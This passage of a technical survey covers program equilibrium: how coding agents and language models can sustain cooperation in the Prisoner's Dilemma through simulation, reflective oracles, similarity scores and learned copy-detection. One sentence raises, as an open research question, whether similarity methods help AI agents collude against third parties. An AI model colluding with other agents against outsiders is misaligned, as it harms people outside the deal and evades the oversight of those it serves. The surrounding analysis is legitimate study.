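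Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can reach a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, in any finite game with any number of players. The players must be able to produce the payoffs on average with a shared coin, and each player must get strictly more than its punishment payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payoffs include 1 for each player. The result does not cover the unequal outcome (1.5, 0), which programs that compare source code can reach, because player 2's payoff of 0 is no more than its punishment payoff.

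Now suppose each program has its own random numbers. Player 1 can still simulate player 2's program, but the simulation uses player 1's numbers instead of player 2's. If player 2's program defects at random, the simulated move may differ from player 2's real move.

The lack of shared randomness doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs are additively separable and depend only on how often each player cooperates. Suppose both programs cooperate until they see a defection, and player 2 switches to one that defects with probability q. Player 2 gains q by cooperating less. But player 1 sees a defection with probability at least q(1 − ε) and responds by defecting, which lowers player 2's payoff by at least 2q(1 − ε). Switching therefore leaves player 2 worse off when ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues prove that in additively separable games with any number of players, programs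 without shared randomness can reach any combination of payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently, provided each player gets more than its punishment payoff.

Their example with three pirates shows what can go wrong in other games. The pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. If pirate 1 defects, he gets 14, unless both others have hired lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, the other two can hire lawyers whenever pirate 1 defects, so cooperation can be an equilibrium.

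Without shared random numbers, pirate 1 can gain by submitting a program that defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two pirates sees a defection in its own simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Even if that probability is exactly 3/4, they often fail to hire lawyers at the right moment, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, he gets about 10.66. He gets only 10 by cooperating.

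Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulating more cleverly would not help the pirates. Without shared randomness, full cooperation is not an equilibrium for any programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, assuming the programs can't punish an opponent by refusing to halt.

Separate random numbers can make cooperation harder even with two players. In a game of trust, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, player 2 expects

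(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

This is 2 at q = 0 but 2.25 at q = 1/4, so player 2 gains by sometimes being greedy. If player 1 instead runs two simulations with separate random numbers and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 expects

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³

This is highest at q = 0, so player 2 does best by always returning $4. Player 1 can run two simulations here because player 2's program returns the money without simulating anyone. The programs described above, which don't use shared randomness, can't sustain this outcome.

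| Shared random numbers | Games, with any number of players | Can simulation reach all payoffs strictly above the punishment level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | All finite games | Yes, including payoffs that need a shared coin |
| No | Additively separable games, including our Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes |
| No | Other games | Not always, as with the pirates |

It is still an open question exactly which outcomes simulating programs can reach without shared randomness.

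### What it means to compute an oracle in the limit

No program can compute all the answers of a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the oracle's probability of answering 1 to any question. Then a new version of the liar could compute the oracle's answer about the liar, instead of asking for it, and do the opposite. This liar uses no randomness, so the oracle must give a definite, correct answer about it. An estimate to within 1/3 is enough to tell a definite 1 from a definite 0, so the liar would always make the oracle's answer false, which is a contradiction.

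Leike and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of computation, called limit computation, is possible. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that approaches the right value. We can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but we can't generally tell how close that guess is.

For example, we can compute in the limit whether a program ever finishes. We guess that it runs forever, run it, and change the guess if it finishes. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But while the guess is "runs forever", we don't know whether it will change.

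Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm puts all possible questions in a list and searches for consistent answers:

1. At stage k, assign each of the first k questions a probability of answering 1, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, using these answers, and reject the assignment if it contradicts what the programs do.
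3. If the assignment passes, extend it to stage k + 1 by adding a question and refining the earlier probabilities slightly.
4. If no extension passes, go back and try a different assignment at an earlier stage.

The search can keep a wrong answer for a long time. For example, it may assign the liar's question a probability of 1/4 and keep that answer until k is large enough for the liar to finish running. The liar then outputs 1 with probability about 3/4, which contradicts the answer, so the search has to backtrack.

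The search never gets stuck, because reflective oracles exist and the rounded answers of any such oracle pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many assignments, so the search returns to it only finitely often and eventually settles on one assignment. The method is impractical because stage 10 already has more than 10³⁰ assignments.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also point out that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because an oracle may treat a program that never finishes as outputting 1 with any probability, including one that no program can compute even in the limit.

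Copies might also use this search to share an oracle without a physical device. Two players who run the same search, with the questions and candidate answers in the same order, approach the same oracle. Exact copies could carry the search in their source code. If both stopped at the same stage, they would use the same estimate and cooperate with the same probability, even if the estimate was wrong. But the order of the search doesn't depend on the payoffs, so they might both defect.

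Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that players who are not copies all use the same reflective oracle. They suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Neither they nor Leike and colleagues prove that any cooperative oracle is limit-computable, and neither do the posts that introduce such oracles. The search above can reject an untruthful assignment after a finite check. It doesn't carry over directly, because to reject an assignment that isn't Pareto optimal, it would have to establish that a better complete oracle exists. The existence proof for cooperative oracles relies on compactness and gives no procedure for finding one. The usual results about reflective oracles look for a fixed point among complete sets of answers. According to *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, the early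 results about cooperative oracles were in a different setting, but their existence proof can be translated into the usual one.

An oracle with a narrower task can be fully computable. *Resource limited reflective oracles* describes one that answers truthfully about programs that consult it, if they finish quickly enough. This avoids the new liar, because a program that had to compute the oracle's answer about itself would run too long for the guarantee to cover it. But the oracle only has to answer truthfully, so it need not select the best fixed point.

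### Ruling out outcomes cell by cell

*Distributed Cooperation* describes how players can themselves find a good outcome of a single game. The method divides the possible outcomes into small cells, and the players rule out cells in turn until one is left. A player rules out a cell by adopting a response rule that accepts no outcome in it.

We can try this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a coarse grid that splits each player's probability of cooperating at 1/2. The players judge each cell by the payoffs at its midpoint, where each probability is 1/4 or 3/4. We name each cell with two letters, player 1's first, where C means a probability of at least 1/2 and D means a probability of at most 1/2.

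| | Player 2 at least 1/2 | Player 2 at most 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 at least 1/2 | CC: 0.75, 0.75 | CD: −0.25, 1.25 |
| Player 1 at most 1/2 | DC: 1.25, −0.25 | DD: 0.25, 0.25 |

Before each round, a random number generator divides the cells that are already ruled out between the players. Each player then picks a new response rule, which must meet three conditions:

1. It satisfies the requirements of Kakutani's theorem, so it always accepts some response and never jumps suddenly.
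2. It rules out every cell assigned to that player.
3. Among the remaining cells, it rules out the player's least favourite ones first. If a player is indifferent between two cells, one that is better for the others ranks higher.

In round 1, player 1 rules out CD, its least favourite cell, where it cooperates and player 2 defects. It can't also rule out DD, its next least favourite, because it would then have no acceptable response when player 2 mostly defects. For the same reasons, player 2 rules out only DC.

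In round 2, the remaining cells are CC and DD, and both players prefer CC. There are four ways to divide responsibility for CD and DC:

- If one player has to rule out both, it can't. It would have to switch abruptly from defecting to cooperating when the other player's probability passed 1/2. There are two assignments of this kind, one for each player.
- If each player keeps the cell it ruled out in round 1, neither can add DD, for the same reason as before.
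- If they swap, player 1 is responsible for DC and can also rule out DD by always cooperating with probability above 1/2. Player 2 can do the same.

The generator repeats its choice until it picks the swap, which leaves only CC. Each player first refuses to be exploited, then agrees not to exploit the other in exchange for the same assurance.

A similar exchange lets the procedure continue in games with more players and more moves. If at least two cells remain, some player can rule out its least favourite cell by moving towards another remaining one, provided that the generator divides the earlier cells suitably. The last cell is Pareto optimal if we compare only midpoints, because any cell that improved on it would rank higher for everyone and would have lasted longer.

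The procedure needs no oracle, but the players must share the grid and the random assignments. Each must also rely on the other to follow the rules. After the swap, player 1 cooperates with probability above 1/2 whatever player 2 does. If player 2 then submitted a program that always defects, player 1 would lose more than 1/2. A commenter suggested looking for proof-based programs that could play this game. Such programs might let each player check that the other will follow the rules.

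The same commenter found a flaw in the use of midpoints. Suppose that two cells in a game with three players have these payoffs:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of cell A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Midpoint of cell B | 100 | 100 | 2.9999999 |
| Another outcome very close to the midpoint of cell B | 100 | 100 | 3 |

If we compare only the midpoints, B is not a Pareto improvement on A, because player 3 loses a ten-millionth of a unit. The procedure may therefore end at A, even though the outcome in the last row gives players 1 and 2 an extra 98 each without reducing player 3's payoff. Smaller cells bring each midpoint closer to the other outcomes in its cell, but they don't guarantee that such improvements will disappear.

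The flaw matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a midpoint is Pareto optimal among the midpoints, at least one player's probability is in the top interval and can rise only slightly. So no Pareto improvement on that midpoint can improve either player's payoff by more than one and a half times the width of an interval, and we can make the intervals as narrow as we like.

The author accepted this objection to *Distributed Cooperation* and proposed a weaker goal. With small enough cells, the procedure should end close to an outcome where no alternative makes every player better off by more than some small amount δ. The author planned to work on a proof. This version would also drop the tie-breaking rule in condition 3, which the commenter had thought unlikely to follow from a more general decision theory. But it would still allow the procedure to end at A, because player 3 gains nothing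 from the better outcome.

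## When the copies are not identical

A cooperative oracle can make two matching programs cooperate because mutual cooperation is one of the fixed points their code allows. A very small change to one of the programs can remove that fixed point.

### Undercutting by a small amount

Let player 1 keep the matching program, and let player 2 submit an undercutting program, which always cooperates a little less than it predicts player 1 will:

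```
undercutting = "ask the oracle about other_text, and cooperate with probability
                max(p − δ, 0), where p is the probability that it cooperates"
```

Here δ is a small positive number. The program can use the matching program's binary search and coin flips, with δ added to each threshold, so the two source texts might differ in only one place. The players' probabilities must satisfy

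p = q

q = max(p − δ, 0)

If p were above 0, the second equation would make q smaller than p, which the first equation rules out, so both probabilities are 0. For example, suppose δ is 0.01 and the oracle's answers imply that both players are certain to cooperate. Player 2 would cooperate with probability 0.99, so the answers would be false. Answers that implied 0.99 for both players would also be false, because player 2 would cooperate with probability 0.98.

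Each player gets 0 no matter how small δ is or which reflective oracle the players share, because there is only one fixed point. If δ were exactly 0, each could get 1.

The oracle's perfect accuracy is part of the reason. Suppose the players instead consulted a device whose reports could be off by up to δ, and it reported that both players cooperate for certain. Player 1 would then cooperate for certain, while player 2 would cooperate with probability 1 − δ, which is within the permitted error. Player 1 would get 1 − 2δ and player 2 would get 1 + δ, so player 2 would gain by undercutting. The 2018 work on cooperative oracles defends the matching program's strictness on the grounds that if a program tolerates even mild exploitation, other designers have a reason to exploit it.

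A designer who knows that she faces the matching program has no reason to undercut it, since that lowers her payoff from 1 to 0. Cooperation can still fail if a designer expects a more tolerant opponent, or by accident. If a fault makes player 2's matching program defect one time in a million, whatever the oracle answers, then q = 0.999999p, and mutual defection is again the only fixed point.

### Near-copies of NicerBot

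NicerBot copes much better. It cooperates unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise matches, so its shortfall from certain cooperation is 1 − ε times its opponent's. An undercutting program's shortfall is δ more than its opponent's. If player 1 submits NicerBot and player 2 undercuts it,

1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q)

1 − q = (1 − p) + δ

Putting the first equation into the second gives 1 − q = δ/ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, player 2's shortfall is 0.1, so q = 0.90 and p = 0.91. The payoffs are

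U1 = 2 × 0.90 − 0.91 = 0.89

U2 = 2 × 0.91 − 0.90 = 0.92

Player 2 gets slightly more than player 1, but less than the payoff of 1 it would have got by matching. The table shows how cooperation declines as player 2 undercuts by more, with ε fixed at 0.1.

| δ | p (NicerBot) | q (undercutting) | NicerBot's payoff | Undercutting program's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
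| 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Cooperation depends on the ratio of δ to ε. This is a reason not to make ε as small as possible, even though a small ε takes no extra computation and limits the loss against defectors. With an ε of one in a million, NicerBot cooperates fully with its copy, but an opponent that undercuts by one in a million ends up never cooperating.

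Two NicerBots with different values of ε, ε₁ and ε₂, still cooperate fully. Combining their two equations gives 1 − p = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − p), so p = 1 unless both values are 0. One player can therefore submit the plain matching program, which has ε = 0, and both will still cooperate if the other player's ε is above 0.

The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot as cooperating with a probability ε higher than the one it predicts for its opponent, and objects that it is not a best response to itself. The objection is correct if the program literally adds ε to q, because it then cooperates for certain as soon as q reaches 1 − ε, and an opponent that cooperates with exactly that probability gets 2 − (1 − ε) = 1 + ε. It also rewards undercutting. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it cooperates for certain and gets 0.98, while its opponent cooperates with probability 0.99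 and gets 1.01. The version of NicerBot used above avoids this problem because it cooperates for certain only if its opponent does.

### Opponents that cooperate whatever happens

The earlier table of fixed points shows that the matching program defects against a best-response program and cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Against the unconditional cooperator it gets 1, when it could have got 2 by defecting. The 2018 work on cooperative oracles says that a satisfactory program should defect against an opponent that cooperates regardless. It also considers an opponent whose probability of cooperating is 0.1 higher than player 1's, up to a maximum of 1. The best reply is to cooperate with probability 0.9, which gives 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, but the matching program cooperates for certain and gets 1.

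Barasz and colleagues make the same complaint about FairBot. They argue that the world isn't neatly divided into agents and other things, and that any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions can count as an unconditional cooperator or defector. A program shouldn't make concessions to a rock because the rock hasn't fallen on it. They add that some things can't respond to what you do but have interests that you care about. If you would rather cooperate with them than exploit them, the payoffs are no longer those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

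A program that responds only to q can't solve this problem. When two matching programs cooperate fully, q is 1 for each of them, just as it is for a program facing an unconditional cooperator. A program that defected whenever q was 1 would therefore defect against its cooperating copy too. Fair sets don't solve the problem either, because if a player accepts every p ≤ q, its move here depends on which cooperative oracle is chosen.

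The program needs information about what its opponent would do in other circumstances. PrudentBot gets it by proving how its opponent plays against a defector, and an oracle can supply the same information. Let c be the probability that the opponent would cooperate with a program that always defects. Player 1 could then run a "capped program", which cooperates with probability min(q, 1 − c) by querying the oracle about both quantities at each threshold. The capped program never cooperates with a defector, so c is 0 when it plays its own copy, and the two copies match each other as before. The table compares the capped program with the matching program, assuming a cooperative oracle.

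| Opponent | Matching program's payoff | Capped program's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its exact copy | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperates with probability 0.1 more than player 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| NicerBot with ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The capped program meets both of the 2018 demands but does worse against NicerBot, which cooperates less when short-changed. Oesterheld's example of a designer who picks from a list of programs raises a similar worry, since some on that list cooperate only with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. So the matching program's generosity is a clear flaw against rocks, but it may be worth keeping against programs whose designers might care how others treat a cooperator.

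### Different ideas of fairness

Two designers may both want to avoid exploitation and still disagree about what counts as fair. The Ultimatum Game shows this more simply than the Prisoner's Dilemma. A proposer suggests how to divide $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

A responder who accepts any positive offer gives the proposer no reason to offer more than a dollar. A responder who rejects anything below $90 might get $90 from a proposer who gives in, so giving in encourages such demands. But if the proposer also insists on $90, neither gets anything.

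A responder can discourage greed at a lower cost by rejecting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose she considers $50 fair and receives an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 50. She rejects it with probability

r = y(50 − x)/(100 − x)

where y is a number from 1 to 2 that sets how severe she is. The proposer's expected payoff is

(100 − x)(1 − r) = 100 − x − y(50 − x)

When y = 1, this is 50 for every x, so the proposer neither gains nor loses by offering less than half. When y is above 1, each extra dollar he claims lowers his expected payoff by y − 1 dollars, so he does best to offer half. If y were above 2, the formula would give a probability above 1 for an offer of nothing.

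Suppose the proposer honestly believes that he should get $60 and the responder $40, and let y = 1. The responder rejects his offer with probability 10/60 = 1/6. He gets 60 × 5/6 = $50 on average, and she gets 40 × 5/6 = $33⅓. If she rejected every unfair offer, both would get nothing. With y = 1.2, she would reject one time in five, for average payoffs of $48 and $32, and he would have a reason to offer half.

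Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* applies the idea to four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with other payoffs. Mutual cooperation throughout gives each player 12 in total, and mutual defection gives each 8. A player who considers 12 each fair can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its opponent, because the opponent gains nothing by refusing the equal split. An opponent who thinks the first player deserves 11 can accept this outcome too, because the first player gets only 10. Both do better than they would under mutual defection.

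Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, in which each player receives what the other considers that player's fair share. In the Ultimatum Game example, the proposer would get $50 and the responder $40. The players would lose $10, compared with an average of $16.67 when the responder rejects one offer in six. However, the proposer gets $50 whether he claims $50 or $60, so he gains nothing by moderating his claim. A commenter expected the penalties to shrink towards zero between intelligent agents that had fully exchanged their decision procedures, and thought larger penalties made sense when agents trust each other less.

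We can combine two of Garrabrant's fair sets to see how much such a disagreement lowers the payoffs in our game. Suppose player 1 wants equality and accepts only p ≤ q, while player 2 wants to cooperate 90% of the time with a full cooperator and applies the limit q ≤ (0.69 + 1.2p)/2.1. The best outcome for both players within these limits is p = q = 23/30, so each gets about 0.77. Two copies of player 2's program also get this much each. Against an egalitarian opponent, player 2's designer would have got 1 by asking for equality, so her extra demand only lowers her payoff.

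None of this settles what a designer should regard as fair. A stricter demand makes more opponents refuse, while a weaker one lets more of them take advantage. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. That outcome is $50 each in the Ultimatum Game and mutual cooperation in our game. The 2018 work left open whether any general decision rule would lead programs to it.

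### Cooperating with similar programs

The programs so far have needed detailed information about each other, either the full source code or exact probabilities. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues give each program only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. Designers submit rules for turning this number into a move.

The simplest rule is to cooperate if the number is at or below some threshold. Let the players' thresholds be θ₁ and θ₂. Player 1 sees |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z₁ and player 2 sees |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z₂, where the noise terms Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the difference is 1/4. Player 1 then cooperates if Z₁ is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and player 2 cooperates if Z₂ is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

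If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose player 1's designer lowers her threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. The real difference becomes x, and

p = P(x + Z₁ ≤ 1 − x) = 1 − 2x

q = P(x + Z₂ ≤ 1) = 1 − x

U1 = 2(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 1

Lowering the threshold makes player 1 defect more, but it also makes the programs less similar, so player 2 defects more as well. In our game the two effects cancel for player 1, whose payoff stays the same, so the pair is an equilibrium, but only a weak one. Player 2's payoff falls to 1 − 3x. If cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, lowering the threshold would reduce player 1's payoff to 2 − x.

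A small difference between these programs reduces cooperation only slightly. With x = 0.01, they cooperate with probabilities 0.98 and 0.99, whereas undercutting the matching program by 0.01 eliminates cooperation. The threshold programs respond to a difference that the designers fixed when they submitted the programs, so one program's reduced cooperation doesn't lower the other's.

Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium. For instance, if both players use a threshold of 1/2, each gets 0.5. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is an equilibrium too, and both players then defect.

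The shape of the noise matters, but its scale does not, because the designers can raise their thresholds in proportion. If the noise follows a bell curve, the equilibria in our game are the equal thresholds at or below the curve's peak, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

A player might also try to fake similarity. Suppose each player can make the other see a difference of 0 with probability m. Against a program with a threshold of 1, a program that always defects then gets 2 with probability m and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2m. Faking therefore undermines full cooperation in our game only if it works more than half the time.

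### Which outcomes similarity can support

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves two general theorems. The first is that any outcome that gives both players at least their punishment payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. These are the same outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can reach by comparing source code. The measure needs only two values, 0 when both players submit their equilibrium programs and 1 otherwise. Each program punishes the other when the value is 1.

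A measure chosen in this way may have little to do with similarity. For example, one program might always cooperate when the measured difference is 0, and another only two thirds of the time. The measure could assign a difference of 0 to this pair but a large difference to two copies of the first program. When the pair played our game, the first program would then get 1/3 and the second 4/3.

The second theorem rules out such unequal results for threshold programs under three conditions on the measure:

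- It treats the two players alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than that program's own copy does.
- A program can look as different from its opponent as the measure allows, whatever strategy it plays.

In a symmetric game with additively separable payoffs, such as ours, any equilibrium that is Pareto optimal among the equilibria then gives both players the same payoff. The proof mainly relies on the fact that a player who gets less can often do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. If copying doesn't help, there is another profitable change or a better equilibrium. The result doesn't hold for programs that compare source code, which can be in an equilibrium with payoffs of 1.5 and 0.

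The theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that a learning program would find one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with small neural networks of about 9,000 parameters. So that the networks would have to learn to cooperate, they designed a version of the game where each move is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close each player's function is to them. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Each network also received a noisy measure of how far its outputs were from the other network's.

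The researchers first trained each network separately to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated networks. They then trained the two networks against each other for 1,000 turns, adjusting each in turn to increase its own payoff.

| | Without the first stage | With the first stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 26 | 28 |
| Runs that ended in partial cooperation | 0 | 26 |
| Average payoff | −5.26 | −2.77 |

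With the first stage, the average payoff was a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average. To check whether the networks had reached an equilibrium, the researchers tried 10,000 small random changes to each one. In all but one of the successful runs, none of these changes raised the network's payoff.

Networks that start at random rarely learn to cooperate, because cooperation is beneficial only if the opponent already rewards similarity. The first stage gives the networks this tendency to reward similarity, so the experiment shows that some cooperation can survive selfish training, but not that selfish training produces it. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly unlearned part of that cooperation. When each network's training took account of how the other would learn, the networks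 sometimes learned to cooperate without the first stage, but no setting produced stable cooperation in more than 5 of 20 follow-up runs.

### Language models that receive a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried a similar idea on nine language models. They used our game with 1 added to every payoff. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and that both players had the same information and were each trying to maximise their own points.

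When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, typically reasoning that defection is dominant and that a similar player will see this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

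Kundu and colleagues explain the common pattern with a modified equilibrium. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, it is the twin argument. In our game, a player in mutual cooperation expects 2(1 − b) from switching to defection and 1 from staying, so mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2. A player in mutual defection expects 2b − 1 from switching to cooperation and 0 from staying, so mutual defection is stable when b is at most 1/2.

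This agrees with the evidential threshold of 3/4 given earlier, which applies to the probability that the moves match, averaged over the player's two options. If the other player copies with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses independently, that average is 3/4, because independent choices match half the time on average.

The theory also predicts that models should cooperate at lower similarity scores when cooperation is worth more. When cooperating gave the other player 5 or 10 points instead of 2, the predicted thresholds were 20% and 10%, and three of the five models tested reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. The wording also affected cooperation, which the theory doesn't predict. When the researchers expressed the same scores as percentages of difference, one model cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

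A more serious weakness is that most models didn't account for whether the score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test had supposedly produced it, but this made little difference, even when the test consisted of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two models identified those scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

The researchers then computed real similarity scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the models' answers differed so much that the models almost always defected when they saw the scores, and they averaged only 0.02 in our payoffs. When the models instead judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations on the same test, they gave much higher scores and got 0.62.

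That looks like an improvement, but the cooperating models can still be exploited. GPT-5.4 mini received high similarity scores on most tests but defects whatever the score, so a model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets −1. A measure of similarity helps only if it reflects how the programs will play this game. The theorems about thresholds assume that it does, but a score based on moral dilemmas or exam questions may not.

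Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists as open questions whether such methods resist manipulation and whether they help agents collude against third parties. In an earlier comparison, contracts that let agents pay one another depending on their moves brought language models 80% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, on average over four games. The best similarity scores do about as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but results vary widely with the test and how the score is computed.

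Similar models may also do better together without receiving a score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, among 276 pairs of language models playing eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel and creative results. Some of these games reward players for understanding each other. In one, a player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word. Success in such games doesn't show that a model would give up a gain from defecting.

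Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, study agents that have to infer how similar they are to the other player. These agents are uncertain about their own decision procedures and treat their own deliberation as evidence of what a similar partner will do. In simple social dilemmas, they consistently settled on cooperation.

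## Agents that do not know whether they face a copy

A player rarely has proof that its opponent is a copy, or even a reliable similarity score, so it may have to judge from the opponent's past actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents.

The agents in this theory predict their own moves as well as their surroundings, whereas an ordinary learning agent treats its own behaviour as separate from what it predicts. Each hypothesis, called a universe, describes both the agent's behaviour and everything else. An agent's own move can therefore be evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what the other player will do.

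### A player's own move as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues give an abstract example with two universes, which we can translate into our game. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second. The players randomise independently within each universe, so neither move affects the other. Player 1 considers the two universes equally likely.

If player 1 cooperates, it is probably in the first universe, where player 2 probably cooperates too. The probability that player 2 cooperates is then

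(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

If player 1 defects, the same calculation gives q = 0.18. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64 and defecting 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, so player 1 cooperates. A causal decision theorist would not treat the move she is considering as evidence, so she would put q at 0.5 in both cases and defect.

With our payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever it raises the predicted probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/2. Here it raises that probability by 0.64.

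This kind of evidence weakens as a player learns its own tendencies. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round, which makes the first universe 81 times as likely as the second. In the second round, player 2's predicted probability of cooperating is 0.90 if player 1 cooperates and 0.82 if player 1 defects. That difference of 0.08 is too small to justify cooperating, so player 1 defects. Cooperation can last only if each new move still gives a player evidence about the other.

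### Learning that the other player is a copy

In the main example of Meulemans and colleagues, two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about its payoff in the current round. They have no reason to reward or punish each other, so every round is a one-shot game and earlier rounds matter only as evidence.

A policy here is a deterministic rule that gives a move for every possible history. In this section, a player's "copy" is a player with the same policy, even if their programs are written differently. Each player initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool as its own. The two players are in fact identical and start with the same beliefs, but neither knows this.

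Since they make the same calculations, they always make the same move. Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let m_k be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects for k rounds against an opponent that does the same. If the players are copies, one draw explains both players' moves, so this history has probability m_k. If they are independent, it takes two draws, and the probability is m_k². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

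αm_k/(αm_k + (1 − α)m_k²) = α/(α + (1 − α)m_k)

Player 1 then considers its next move. If player 2 is a copy, it will make the same move. If it is an independent draw, player 1's move reveals nothing about it. Neither choice changes the probability that player 2 is a copy, because a single policy is as likely to make a given move under one hypothesis as under the other. Choosing to cooperate instead of defecting therefore raises the predicted probability that player 2 cooperates by exactly the probability that it is a copy. Cooperation pays when

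α/(α + (1 − α)m_k) > 1/2

which simplifies to

α > m_k/(1 + m_k)

Before the first round, m_k is 1, so α must be above 1/2. Each round of mutual defection rules out some policies, which lowers m_k and so the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that one policy in ten defects forever against a defector, and that in each round half of the other policies that have defected so far switch to cooperating. Then m_k = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ.

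| Rounds of mutual defection so far (k) | m_k | α must be above | Probability of a copy if α = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.355 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.245 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.53 |

Two players with α = 0.15 defect four times and cooperate in the fifth round. Fewer than 3% of policies would make these five moves, so when each player sees that the other also cooperated, the probability that they are copies rises to 0.86. They then cooperate forever, because further matching moves can never make a copy less likely.

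The players cooperate from the start when α = 0.6, but never when α = 0.05. In the second case, m_k stays above 0.1 however long they play, so the threshold stays above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, which is more than α. Even with an endless record of identical moves, the probability of a copy rises only towards 0.34, because constant defection is too common in the pool to be strong evidence of copying.

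These players would cooperate more readily if cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, because a probability of 1/3 would then be enough. Players with α = 0.15 would start cooperating after two rounds of defection, and players with α = 0.05 after eight.

### Meeting someone else

Deterministic copies with matching histories always make the same move. If an opponent that is not a copy makes a different move from the agent's, the agent therefore assigns probability 0 to facing a copy and defects from then on.

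This limits how much an opponent can exploit it. Against a program that always defects, an agent with α = 0.15 cooperates only once, in the fifth round, and loses 1. Against a program that always cooperates, the same agent defects in the first round, learns from the mismatch that it isn't facing a copy, and gets 2 in every round. An agent with α = 0.6 cooperates in the first round, takes the unconditional cooperator for a copy, and gets only 1 in every round, as the matching program does.

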